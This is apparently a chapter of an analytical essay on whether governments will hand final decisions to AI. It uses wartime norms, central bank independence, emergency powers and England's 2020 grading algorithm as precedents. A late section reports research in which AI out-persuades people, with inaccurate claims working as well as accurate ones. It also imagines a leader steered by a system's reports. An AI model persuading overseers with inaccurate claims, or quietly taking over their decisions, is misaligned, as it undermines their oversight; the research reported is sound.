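Holwitt found no document showing that Stark had raised the order with President Roosevelt or the navy secretary, and concluded that officers had made a policy that civilians should have decided. HistoryNet's reviewer accepts that there is no such record but doubts that Roosevelt was unaware of the order, since he received so much naval detail and valued deniability. On either account, Roosevelt let the order stand, and the public record does not show whether he ever made a decision about it.

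The benefit took a long time to arrive. American torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode, and Holwitt says that crews could not rely on them until October 1943. By the end of 1942 American submarines had sunk 180 ships, about as many as German submarines sank in two months of that year. In 1944 American submarines sank 603. Over the whole war they destroyed 4.8 million tons of merchant shipping, while Japan had started with 6.3 million tons. The submarine force made up 1.6 per cent of the navy's personnel. The navy therefore broke the rule because it expected an advantage, nearly two years before the results justified doing so. A government could likewise drop effective human control on the basis of a supplier's projections, before results justified it.

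The rule also survived on paper. In April 1944, after its submarines had ignored the 1930 treaty for more than two years, the navy reissued legal instructions that still bound them to it. The judges at Nuremberg found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the 1936 protocol, but did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States had done the same. Lawyers drafting a manual of naval law in 1994 still treated the protocol as in force. A norm can apparently stay in official texts for decades after it stops affecting what anyone does.

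The navy never admitted that the old rule no longer applied, so it never wrote a new one. Slade Cutter, a submarine commander, was sickened after sinking three fishing boats with no survivors. When he asked his admiral what to do about such boats, the admiral replied, "let your conscience be your guide". Another commander, Dudley Morton, ordered his crew to fire on shipwrecked men from a troop transport, many of whom turned out to be Indian prisoners of war. Holwitt blames the navy's silence for creating the conditions for this. The same danger exists if ministries let machines decide while their rules require people to decide, because nobody will write limits for a practice that officially does not happen.

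### Cities

The restraint on bombing cities was much weaker from the start. Jurists drafted rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, but governments never adopted them. Some interwar strategists argued that the threat of brutality against civilians would shorten or prevent wars. In September 1939 Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians in undefended cities. Britain and Germany agreed, although German aircraft were already attacking Warsaw.

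Britain and Germany then gradually abandoned the limits. After German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain began to attack industry in the Ruhr. In August German crews bombed London, probably by mistake. Britain responded by raiding Berlin, and within two weeks Germany had begun the sustained bombing of London. Inaccurate bombing weakened the norm as much as revenge did. The Butt Report, a British study from 1941, found that only about one in three crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. An air force that could not hit a factory at night had to stop bombing, switch to daytime raids and accept heavy losses, or aim at something the size of a city. In February 1942 Britain formally made the morale of industrial workers the target of its bombing. The United States kept to precision attacks for longer, but in March 1945 it burned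 much of Tokyo in one night, killing perhaps 100,000 people.

Each step made the next one easier to defend. "We aim only at military objectives" had no agreed boundary, since railway yards are military objectives and people live around them.

### Gas and nuclear weapons

Gas killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use, though several governments reserved the right to retaliate with gas. Every major power prepared to use gas in the Second World War, but Germany, Britain and the United States did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains this restraint better than revulsion does. Revulsion cannot explain Germany's restraint, because the German state was murdering people with gas in its extermination camps at the time. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, in both cases against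 an enemy that could not retaliate with it.

The economist Thomas Schelling also argued that two enemies who cannot negotiate can still both understand "no gas" because the rule is simple. They could not have settled on "some gas", since each would have had to guess how much, where and against whom.

In *Which norms matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro gives a different explanation. He compared submarine warfare, city bombing and gas in the Second World War, and found that an armed service's *organisational culture*, meaning its settled beliefs about how to win wars, predicted behaviour better than the strength of the international rule did. Germany's submarine arm saw sinking merchant ships as its purpose, and Britain's Bomber Command saw city bombing in a similar way. No major army had built its way of fighting around gas, so generals had little interest in breaking the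 ban.

The American submarine case only partly fits Legro's account. Crews had trained to fight within the rules, and one commander, Richard Voge, later called the order "as startling as the Japanese attack", so the submarine force's culture favored restraint. But naval planners had spent thirty years preparing to blockade Japan, and their culture favored the opposite. Legro's account explains the case if the planners' beliefs are the ones that matter, which is plausible but easier to say in hindsight. For AI advice, the account suggests that courts and diplomatic services, which prize personal judgment, would keep humans as final decision-makers longer than tax offices that already sort cases by score.

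No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Many people credit *deterrence*, the fear that an enemy would strike back. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, calls that explanation "either wrong or incomplete". Her main evidence is American restraint against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam and, in 1991, Iraq. She argues that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as different from all other weapons, and to believe that using them would disgrace a civilised state. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) traces this taboo to grassroots anti-nuclear movements, Cold War power politics and pressure from states without the weapons.

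The taboo took time to form and came close to failing. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024) recounts that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that during the Berlin crisis of 1961 advisers gave President Kennedy a plan whose last phase was general nuclear war.

Defenders of deterrence reply that North Korea and North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed patron in Moscow. Others, whose argument Tannenwald sets out, doubt that a taboo is needed, because the weapons are so destructive, and defence against them so hopeless, that a convention against using them is simply rational. A 2013 survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino suggests that the taboo is shallow among the public. They asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally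 likely to work, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. This bears closely on what happens to a norm once the forbidden option visibly does better, but it is weak evidence about presidents, because respondents bore no responsibility for their answers.

### Why some of these rules held

| Rule | Clear line | Visible breach | Feared reply in kind | Advantage expected from breaking it | Outcome |
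|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine warfare | Clear text, blurred by armed merchant ships | Yes | Weak | Large | Fell in both wars |
| City bombing | No | Yes, but intent was arguable | Strong | Large, in the view of air forces | Fell by stages |
| Gas | Yes | Yes | Strong | Modest and uncertain | Held between the main powers |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Strong in some crises, absent in others | Uncertain | Has held since 1945 |

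Four cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, which tend to occur together, but they do rule out some simple answers. The submarine rule failed even though breaches were easy to see, since a missing ship is hard to hide. Retaliation failed to protect cities and made matters worse, because with no agreed line, each reply became the new starting point. The rules that held had a line that nobody could cross gradually, and those who followed them gave up relatively little. Germany in 1917 and the United States in 1941 both expected submarine warfare to contribute decisively to victory, but nobody could say the same of gas.

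Repeating the earlier two-state game over many years shows how visibility and retaliation can together sustain an agreement to keep humans as final decision-makers. Suppose again that handing over lowers a state's payoff by *c* = 0.4. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 a year. One that secretly hands over gets 3.6 a year until its rival notices and does the same, after which both get 1.6. Suppose also that the government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. If the rival takes *T* years to notice, the cheat's average payoff is 3.6 − 2 × *d*^*T*, so cheating gains nothing as long as *d*^*T* is at least 0.3. With *d* at 0.9, the agreement survives even if discovery takes 11 years. A government that expects to lose office soon might have *d* at 0.7, and then it cheats if it can hide the handover for four years.

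This result is more hopeful than the single-round game's, but it depends on the rival eventually noticing a breach. A rival would readily notice gas on a battlefield, but not that a general had signed an order without thinking. Formal authorship has a clear line and visible breaches, which is a reason to expect states to keep it. Effective authorship has neither, and it erodes gradually, much as the restraint on bombing did. States could draw cruder lines that outsiders could check more easily, such as a minimum time between a recommendation and an order, but these would be the greatest handicap in contests where speed matters.

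The comparison is imperfect because these rules limited what states did to their enemies, not who made the decisions. Human officers stayed in command while breaking them. A government that hands over its decisions also puts its own officials and citizens at risk, so it may have more reason to hesitate than an admiral had in 1941.

### Giving up interest rates

The best-documented peacetime handover is *central bank independence*, in which a central bank sets interest rates without instructions from ministers. Politicians who controlled rates had an incentive to cut them before an election, because the boom would come first and the inflation later.

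The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon in 1983, showed why even a well-meaning government would end up worse off. In a simple version of the model, the government gains b for each percentage point by which inflation, π, exceeds what the public expected, πᵉ, because surprise inflation briefly raises employment. It also loses half the square of the inflation rate, so its payoff is b(π − πᵉ) − π²/2. Once people have fixed their expectations, the government does best by choosing π = b. But people can work this out, so they expect b too. If b is 6, inflation is 6 per cent, nobody is surprised, and the government loses 18 with no gain in employment. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker acts as though b were 2, inflation is 2 per cent and the government's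 loss falls to 2.

The banker knows no more than the minister but faces different temptations, so the minister gets a better result by her own standards. This seriously limits the analogy, since AI advice would be better mainly because it would draw on more knowledge or better reasoning.

Few central banks could set interest rates independently of government in the 1970s. West Germany's could, and it was the usual model of success. New Zealand passed a law making its central bank independent in 1989, the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made independence a condition of joining the euro, and Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within a week of taking office in 1997. States adopted the arrangement without first being defeated by a rival, either because it seemed to work or because investors and treaty partners wanted it.

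The best-known evidence for central bank independence came from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers in 1993. They ranked the central banks of 16 rich countries by independence and compared the ranking with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, at the top, averaged inflation of about 3 per cent, while Italy, New Zealand and Spain, near the bottom, averaged between 7 and 9. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so it was very easy to recommend because it seemed to lower inflation without harming either.

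Later work weakened the causal claim. Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial lobby against inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent bank. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found in 1997 that independence explained little once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had already found in 1992 that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, whereas rapid turnover of central bank governors did. In those countries the law made the central bank the decision-maker, but governments could keep control by dismissing governors, so formal and effective authorship differed. Governments all over the world thus gave up a large power on evidence that was suggestive at best, and they may not wait for proof about AI advice either.

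### Why no formula got the job

Economists had also proposed removing discretion altogether. Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow by a fixed percentage each year, and liked to say that a computer could replace the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In 1993 John Taylor published a formula that described the Fed's recent behaviour quite well. It sets the interest rate equal to inflation, plus 2, plus half the amount by which inflation exceeds 2 per cent, plus half the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 4 per cent and output 2 per cent too low, the formula gives 4 + 2 + 1 − 1, or 6 per cent.

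In 2015 and 2017 the House of Representatives passed bills that would have made the Fed publish a rule of this kind and explain any departure from it, subject to audit. Neither bill became law. The bills would have left a committee free to overrule the formula, but the Fed still opposed them.

The opponents had good technical arguments. In a deep recession, with inflation at 1 per cent and output 7 per cent too low, Taylor's formula gives an interest rate of −1 per cent, which a central bank cannot easily impose. A committee, unlike a formula, can also notice that its data look wrong. This matters because, as Athanasios Orphanides showed in 2001, the formula would often have given officials quite different answers with the figures available at the time than with the later, corrected ones.

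Legislatures do accept formulas in other areas. Social Security pensions in the United States have risen automatically with prices since 1975, so Congress doesn't have to debate the increase every year. Argentina fixed its currency to the dollar by law in 1991 and kept the peg until its economy collapsed a decade later. Politicians seem willing to bind themselves to a rule when the decision is routine or when nobody trusts them any more, but most rich democracies have kept human judgment for interest rates. This is some evidence that the norm of human decision-making is durable. The evidence would be stronger if the rejected formulas had been better. Much of the case against them was that a fixed equation cannot respond to unexpected events, which a capable AI system might handle better than a committee does.

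### Delegates whom a government can replace

Politicians also kept ways to take the power back. Britain's finance minister still sets the inflation target, and the 1998 law lets the government give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, with Parliament's approval. In the United States, the president nominates the Fed's governors and the Senate confirms them.

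Donald Trump has tested the limits of that control. During 2025 he repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, and in August he announced he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, which she denied making. The law allows removal only "for cause". The courts left her in office while they considered the case, and the Supreme Court heard argument in January 2026. That month Jerome Powell, the chair, disclosed that the Justice Department had subpoenaed the Fed and threatened a criminal indictment over his testimony about building works. He called this a pretext for pressure on interest rates. Trump then chose Kevin Warsh as Powell's successor.

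The dispute shows that even a widely admired, decades-old delegation can depend on a president's willingness to leave it alone. This may mildly reassure anyone who worries that handing decisions to an AI system would be irreversible. But Trump's methods all work on people. He can criticise Federal Reserve governors, try to dismiss them and nominate others, and each successor is another economist who can read the same data and explain a vote to Congress.

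When ministers handed control of interest rates to central banks, thousands of people outside the banks could still have set them, and many of those people spent their careers pointing out the banks' mistakes. A cabinet that dismissed its AI adviser, by contrast, would have to find a replacement that performed as well, and it could not expect the dismissed system to warn the public about what had happened.

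## What past emergencies did to who decides

Britain's politicians debated central bank independence for years before they let the Bank of England set interest rates, but in an emergency a government can transfer far larger powers in an afternoon. It can do this using *emergency powers*, the legal authority for an executive to act in a crisis without the usual checks. If governments ever hand final decisions to AI quickly, they will probably do it during a war, an epidemic or a financial collapse, when delay looks most dangerous.

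### How emergency powers work

About nine in ten national constitutions provide for states of emergency, according to *Emergencies*, by the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021). They compare these provisions on six points. Three concern how hard it is to declare an emergency: who may do so, who else must consent, and what events justify it. The other three concern the powers the executive gains: whether it may dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, and seize property or censor the press.

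It also matters who can end an emergency. In South Korea, the president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. When President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the assembly, lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to demand its end, and he lifted it within hours. In the United States, a president can declare a national emergency alone, but Congress can end one only by a measure that the president may veto. Donald Trump vetoed such a measure in March 2019, after both houses voted to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979.

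In the Roman Republic, the consuls appointed a dictator, usually at the Senate's request and for six months at most, so the man who held emergency powers was not the one who decided that they were needed. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) contrasts this constitutional model with a legislative one, in which parliament gives officials special powers by ordinary statute. Stable democracies now mostly use statutes. Courts and parliament stay open, but the powers may have no end date, and the statute can look like any other law. A crisis law that let a ministry automate its decisions would probably take this form, so it might never appear in a count of declared emergencies.

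### Whether courts and legislatures should defer

*Terror in the Balance* (2007), by the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, is the best-known defence of executive power in a crisis. They describe a regular pattern in which the executive acts, Congress goes along, and the courts defer until the danger fades and "judges become bolder". Fisher (2007), a specialist in presidential war powers, accepted most of their description in *Online Symposium* but doubted their defence of the pattern.

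Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, gives three reasons for deference. The executive can act faster than courts or Congress, keep secrets, and command people with training and experience in security. He thinks critics exaggerate the danger of abuse, because a president wants to win elections and cannot hide terrorist attacks. The Brennan Center's review, *Foolish Deference*, summarises the book as arguing that executives make no more mistakes in a crisis than at other times, whereas courts make more. The review doubts that governments really behave as rational actors.

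Stephen Holmes, another critic, argued that rules improve decisions under pressure. He described two nurses who, before giving his daughter an urgent transfusion, stopped to read her blood type aloud from the bag and the chart, then swapped and read again. The check took seconds and guarded against a common, deadly mistake. Posner replies that such rules suit recurring events, because people have learned from earlier cases what usually goes wrong. An unprecedented emergency calls for judgment, and even nurses may break a protocol when it plainly endangers the patient.

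Posner's reasons for deference are about competence, and none applies only to humans. If an AI system were faster and better informed than the president's security staff, the same reasons would favor deferring to the system. Voters could still punish the president for a bad result, but that gives her little reason to examine each recommendation. Posner also doubts that subordinates can restrain a president when she thinks restraint is against her interest, so a rule requiring White House lawyers to review the system's advice might last only as long as she found the rule useful.

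The example of Holmes's nurses suggests a less demanding safeguard: a government could require two officials to confirm separately what a recommendation would do and whom it would affect. They might catch an order against the wrong target, though they couldn't tell whether the strategy was wise.

### What happened to democracies under emergency rule

Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the estimate to 75 per cent. They matched records of declared emergencies to ratings of democracy by more than 3,000 country experts, who identified 54 episodes of serious erosion or breakdown. They also controlled for factors such as economic development and inequality (Good Authority, *Trump declared a controversial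 state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, 2019).

An increase of 75 per cent can still leave a small risk. If a democracy had a 2 per cent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, the chance in an emergency year would be 3.5 per cent. The figure also doesn't show that the emergency caused the decline. A failed coup can lead to both an emergency and a decline, and a president who already intends to jail his opponents has a good reason to declare an emergency first. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this by comparing an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of the illness as well as make it worse.

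The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study describes how rulers in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey used emergency powers to weaken courts, parliaments and the press. Hungary has been under successive states of emergency since 2015, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and its government often used the powers for unrelated purposes. But the institute chose five countries where democracy had already declined, so we can't use the study to estimate how often emergencies end harmlessly.

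Bjørnskov and Voigt tested whether giving governments emergency powers saves lives. They compared deaths in natural disasters using up to 1,511 yearly observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for the number of people affected, national income and the form of government. Countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers had more deaths. They estimated that a difference of 0.18 on a scale of these powers from 0 to 1, which is typical between countries, was associated with about 16 per cent more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power.

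If governments did harm by using the powers, the effect should be larger where they had declared an emergency, but Bjørnskov and Voigt found no significant difference. They note that these estimates are imprecise. Constitutions that grant sweeping powers may instead be more common in countries that handle disasters badly for other reasons. The result is better evidence against the claim that more power saves lives than for the claim that it causes deaths.

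Covid-19 came closer to a natural experiment, because nearly every government faced the same threat at once. By 10 May 2020, 99 of them had declared an emergency. In *This time is different?* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to do so when it gave them more powers under their constitutions. They also found that governments with more recorded infections were significantly more likely to declare an emergency, which contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant.

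Governments have also declared emergencies unlawfully. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, judged 115 of 853 declarations unlawful, or about 13 per cent, and autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. For the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and more likely in countries with a better rule of law. This may partly be because stricter laws are easier to break. Even so, it is a reason not to rely on a strong legal tradition to protect human review in a crisis.

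The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, tracked the response to Covid-19 in 144 countries. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) sets out seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, including discrimination, police abuse, emergency measures without a time limit and excessive limits on the legislature. It does not count lockdowns or postponed elections as violations in themselves. It finds no relationship between violations and reported Covid deaths. That comparison would be less reliable if governments hid deaths, but it gives no support to the idea that governments had to break democratic standards to save lives.

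*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) covers 144 governments' responses to Covid-19 between March 2020 and June 2021, and reports that only 13 committed no violations of democratic standards. The worst violations were minor in 30 countries, moderate in 57 and major in 44. In 39 countries, the response put moderate or major limits on the legislature.

Courts sometimes ruled against governments. In Malawi they ruled a national lockdown unconstitutional because the president had bypassed the legislature, and in Lesotho the High Court ruled the suspension of parliament illegal. El Salvador's judges ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary detentions, but he defied the rulings and later had the judges purged. According to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*, some courts also made governments withdraw useful quarantine and testing rules.

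### Whether the powers go back

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew through a *ratchet effect*, taking on powers and spending in each crisis and giving up only part of them afterwards. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national output in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell back to about 11 per cent by 1948. The ratchet was small on that measure, but Higgs cared more about the scope of government authority than about spending. In 1943 Congress made employers deduct income tax from wages to help pay for the war, and they still do.

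The pandemic record is mixed. The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, and the number with none doubled from 17 to 34. But 43 countries had emergency measures with no time limit in December 2020. These counts stop before the pandemic ended, so they can't show how many of the violations and emergency measures remained afterwards.

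Emergency powers may be easier to end than the organisations that grow during an emergency. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay on how terrorist attacks might damage democracy, tentatively attributes the damage more to the growth of the security apparatus and the politics of fear than to emergency powers themselves. An AI system that a ministry buys in a crisis could also be harder to remove than the emergency law. Parliament can repeal the law in a day, but an expiry date for the system would do little unless the ministry also kept staff who could take over the work.

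### From one ruler to a machine

All this evidence is about which humans decide. Emergencies have usually moved authority from legislators, judges and local officials to a president or prime minister, and none of Bjørnskov and Voigt's six questions covers whether that person understands the decisions. Concentrating authority in one person still leaves it with a human, so the human-authorship norm can survive a dictatorship intact. A president who rules by decree may even have more effective authorship than before, because nobody can make her compromise.

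Concentrating power in one ruler can still lead to humans being removed from decisions. A ruler who takes over the work of parliament, courts and provincial governors soon has more decisions than she can make herself, like the minister with 200 approvals a day. She has to pass most of them to someone or something else, and the emergency has weakened the bodies that might have noticed if nobody was really deciding.

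A crisis could also shift authority directly to a machine if events moved too fast for human review. For example, malicious software might start in one electrical substation and double its reach every minute. An automatic system that cut off the infected stations after one minute would lose two. If an official needed ten minutes to approve the same step, the attack could reach 1,024. After seeing this once, any government would authorise the system in advance, and people would choose its rules instead of approving each disconnection. A legislature can debate those rules in calm times, but ministers choosing them during an attack might approve whatever the supplier had ready.

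Few emergencies stay this fast throughout. Governments had days to decide on lockdowns and weeks to decide whether to extend them. A law could let a system isolate a substation for an hour, after which power would return unless an engineer confirmed the order. That would limit the machine's authority to the part of the crisis where speed matters. The risk is that ministers use a brief need for speed to justify automating decisions for months afterward.

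A leader might also use the crisis to govern through AI instead of officials. After the failed coup of 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government dismissed more than 140,000 people under emergency rule and jailed more than 40,000. Purges on that scale normally hurt the ruler too, since the state loses people who know how to run schools, courts and tax offices. Capable AI would reduce that harm by doing their work. Replacing officials with AI would also remove people who might refuse orders. The Israel Democracy Institute lists hesitation in the security forces among the reasons that Yoon's martial law failed, along with crowds in the streets and the efforts of parliamentary staff.

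Even the leader might then decide less than she appeared to. With the officials gone, she would learn about the country mainly from the system's reports, and she might think she was in full control while the system decided nearly everything she had no time to ask about.

### England's exam grades in August 2020

During the pandemic, the British government handed one large set of public decisions, pupils' exam grades, to an algorithm. It did so to keep grades consistent, not because of speed or a leader's ambition. In March 2020 it closed England's schools to most pupils and cancelled the summer exams, including the A-levels that most pupils headed for university take at 18. Universities still needed grades. Teachers could estimate them but tend to be generous, and a B at one school might not mean the same as a B at another. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exam regulator,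 Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades as close as possible to that of earlier years.

Schools sent in a grade for every pupil in every subject, and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. For larger classes Ofqual's model used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. In simplified form, it calculated the share of pupils at a school who should get each grade as

C + r(q − p)

where C is the share who got that grade at the school in recent years, q is the share that national data predict from this year's pupils' earlier exam results, p is the same prediction for the school's previous pupils, and r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results were on record. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's history pupils usually got the top grade, and the predictions were 12 per cent for this year's class and 8 per cent for earlier ones. With complete records the model allowed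 14 per cent, or about three pupils in a class of 20. The three at the top of the teacher's ranking got the grade. The fourth did not, whatever she might have written in an exam.

In classes of five or fewer pupils, which were too small for the statistics to be reliable, the teachers' grades stood, and in classes of up to about 15 they still counted in part. Private schools benefited because they have more small classes. Their share of top grades (A* and A) rose by 4.7 percentage points on the year before, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives.

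Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, mostly by one step, and raised about 2 per cent. The national results were what Williamson had asked for. Top grades rose from 25 per cent of the total in 2019 to just under 28 per cent, whereas the teachers' grades would have taken them to about 38 per cent. But some pupils lost university places because of how earlier pupils at their school had done, and they could not appeal on the ground that their teacher had ranked them too low.

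The government gave up defending the results four days after they came out. Scotland had withdrawn its own downgraded results on 11 August, two days before England published. Williamson then promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam marks. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. Pupils protested outside the education ministry and chanted against the algorithm, lawyers prepared court challenges, and MPs from the governing party joined the criticism. On 17 August, Ofqual and Williamson gave every pupil the teacher's grade, or the model's where that was higher. The government also lifted its limit on student numbers, and universities had to find room for people they had just rejected or ask them to wait a year.

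Several things made the reversal easy. The harm arrived on a known date, and each pupil harmed could compare her teacher's grade with the formula's. Ministers also had a replacement ready, because Ofqual already held a teacher's grade for every pupil. If it had collected only the rankings, ministers would have had nothing to switch to that week. When an automated system refuses someone a visa or a benefit, that person usually has no second decision to point to.

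The Ofqual case is weaker evidence about how people would respond to superior advice. The model was a fixed formula that used almost no information about individual pupils, and many people would have rejected it even if Ofqual had explained it carefully. A system that graded pupils more accurately than exams do might have angered far fewer people, or only those it left worse off.

Human responsibility was also hard to assign. Ministers had set the goal and approved the approach, but on 26 August Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils at a school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. Ofqual's chief regulator had resigned the day before, and the education ministry's top civil servant lost his job that week. Williamson stayed in office for another year. When he cancelled exams again in January 2021, he said the government would trust teachers rather than algorithms.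 That summer, about 44 per cent of A-level grades were A or A*.

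## Experiments and war games on whether a human with the final say still decides

England's pupils rejected a crude formula that took little account of their own work. Current AI systems are a harder case, because in 2026 they matched or beat skilled people at forecasting events and persuading people, two things government advisers do routinely. Experimenters can therefore give people advice that is better than their own judgment and count how often they follow it, improve on it or make it worse.

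### How good AI advice has become

Metaculus is a website that scores people and AI systems on how well they predict public events. In February Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could pass them by the middle of 2027. On 5 September an AI system won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included some that a ministry might well want answered, such as whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centres and what crude oil would cost. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

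The result should be discounted somewhat because the cup covers only four months ahead and the people who enter are not necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. In a separate comparison in July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. So AI has probably matched skilled humans on short-range questions, and it is far cheaper. A forecast from top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that another such company, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

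A minister choosing a policy needs to know what will happen if she adopts it and what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on them. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a government about a policy's effect. Crime may well be higher next year in a district that gets extra police, because governments send police where crime is already rising. To study how well AI separates cause from correlation, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing a single decision.

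It is now reasonable to claim that AI advice is better than human advice for many of the predictions that feed into decisions about going to war, dividing a budget or suspending a civil right, but the claim is unproven for the decisions themselves. There is no comparable test of whether AI makes those decisions better than people do, partly because nobody can replay a war, a treaty or a pardon, and partly because people disagree about what the right answer would be.

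The evidence on persuasion is stronger but less reassuring. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

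The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters because they wrote more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. The number of factual claims a persuader made strongly predicted how much people changed their opinions. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

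A minister who tests a recommendation by questioning the system that made it may come away more confident without having learned whether the advice is right. Her office could limit the system to short, slow answers, which seems worth trying, though she would also get less information. The effects faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that offers little protection if she signs the same day.

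### Whether people notice bad advice

Reviewers can err by following a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong (*automation bias*), or by rejecting a machine's advice even when it is known to be more reliable than the alternative (*algorithm aversion*).

Laws on human oversight mostly assume that officials can oversee algorithms reliably. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) sorted 41 policies by what they ask of people. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and the strictest demand meaningful human involvement. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight. He would require an agency to show that its chosen form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to publish the evidence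 for public approval.

The best-known experiments on civil servants complicate that conclusion. In three Dutch studies published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction that clashed with other evidence and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no more deference to the algorithm than to the expert in any of the studies, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants. In the second study, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third study did not, perhaps because they took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused parents of benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm.

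These results are more reassuring about the effect of algorithms than about whether officials decide for themselves. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured automation bias as the difference between how people treat advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. An official who approves whatever either one recommends shows no bias on that measure, even though she isn't effectively making the decisions.

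In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a national-security task. Each person tried to identify a military target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Because people answered first, the researchers could see who dropped a right answer after bad advice and who kept a wrong one despite good advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If ministers are like the people in this survey, a short briefing on AI could make some of them worse at reviewing its advice.

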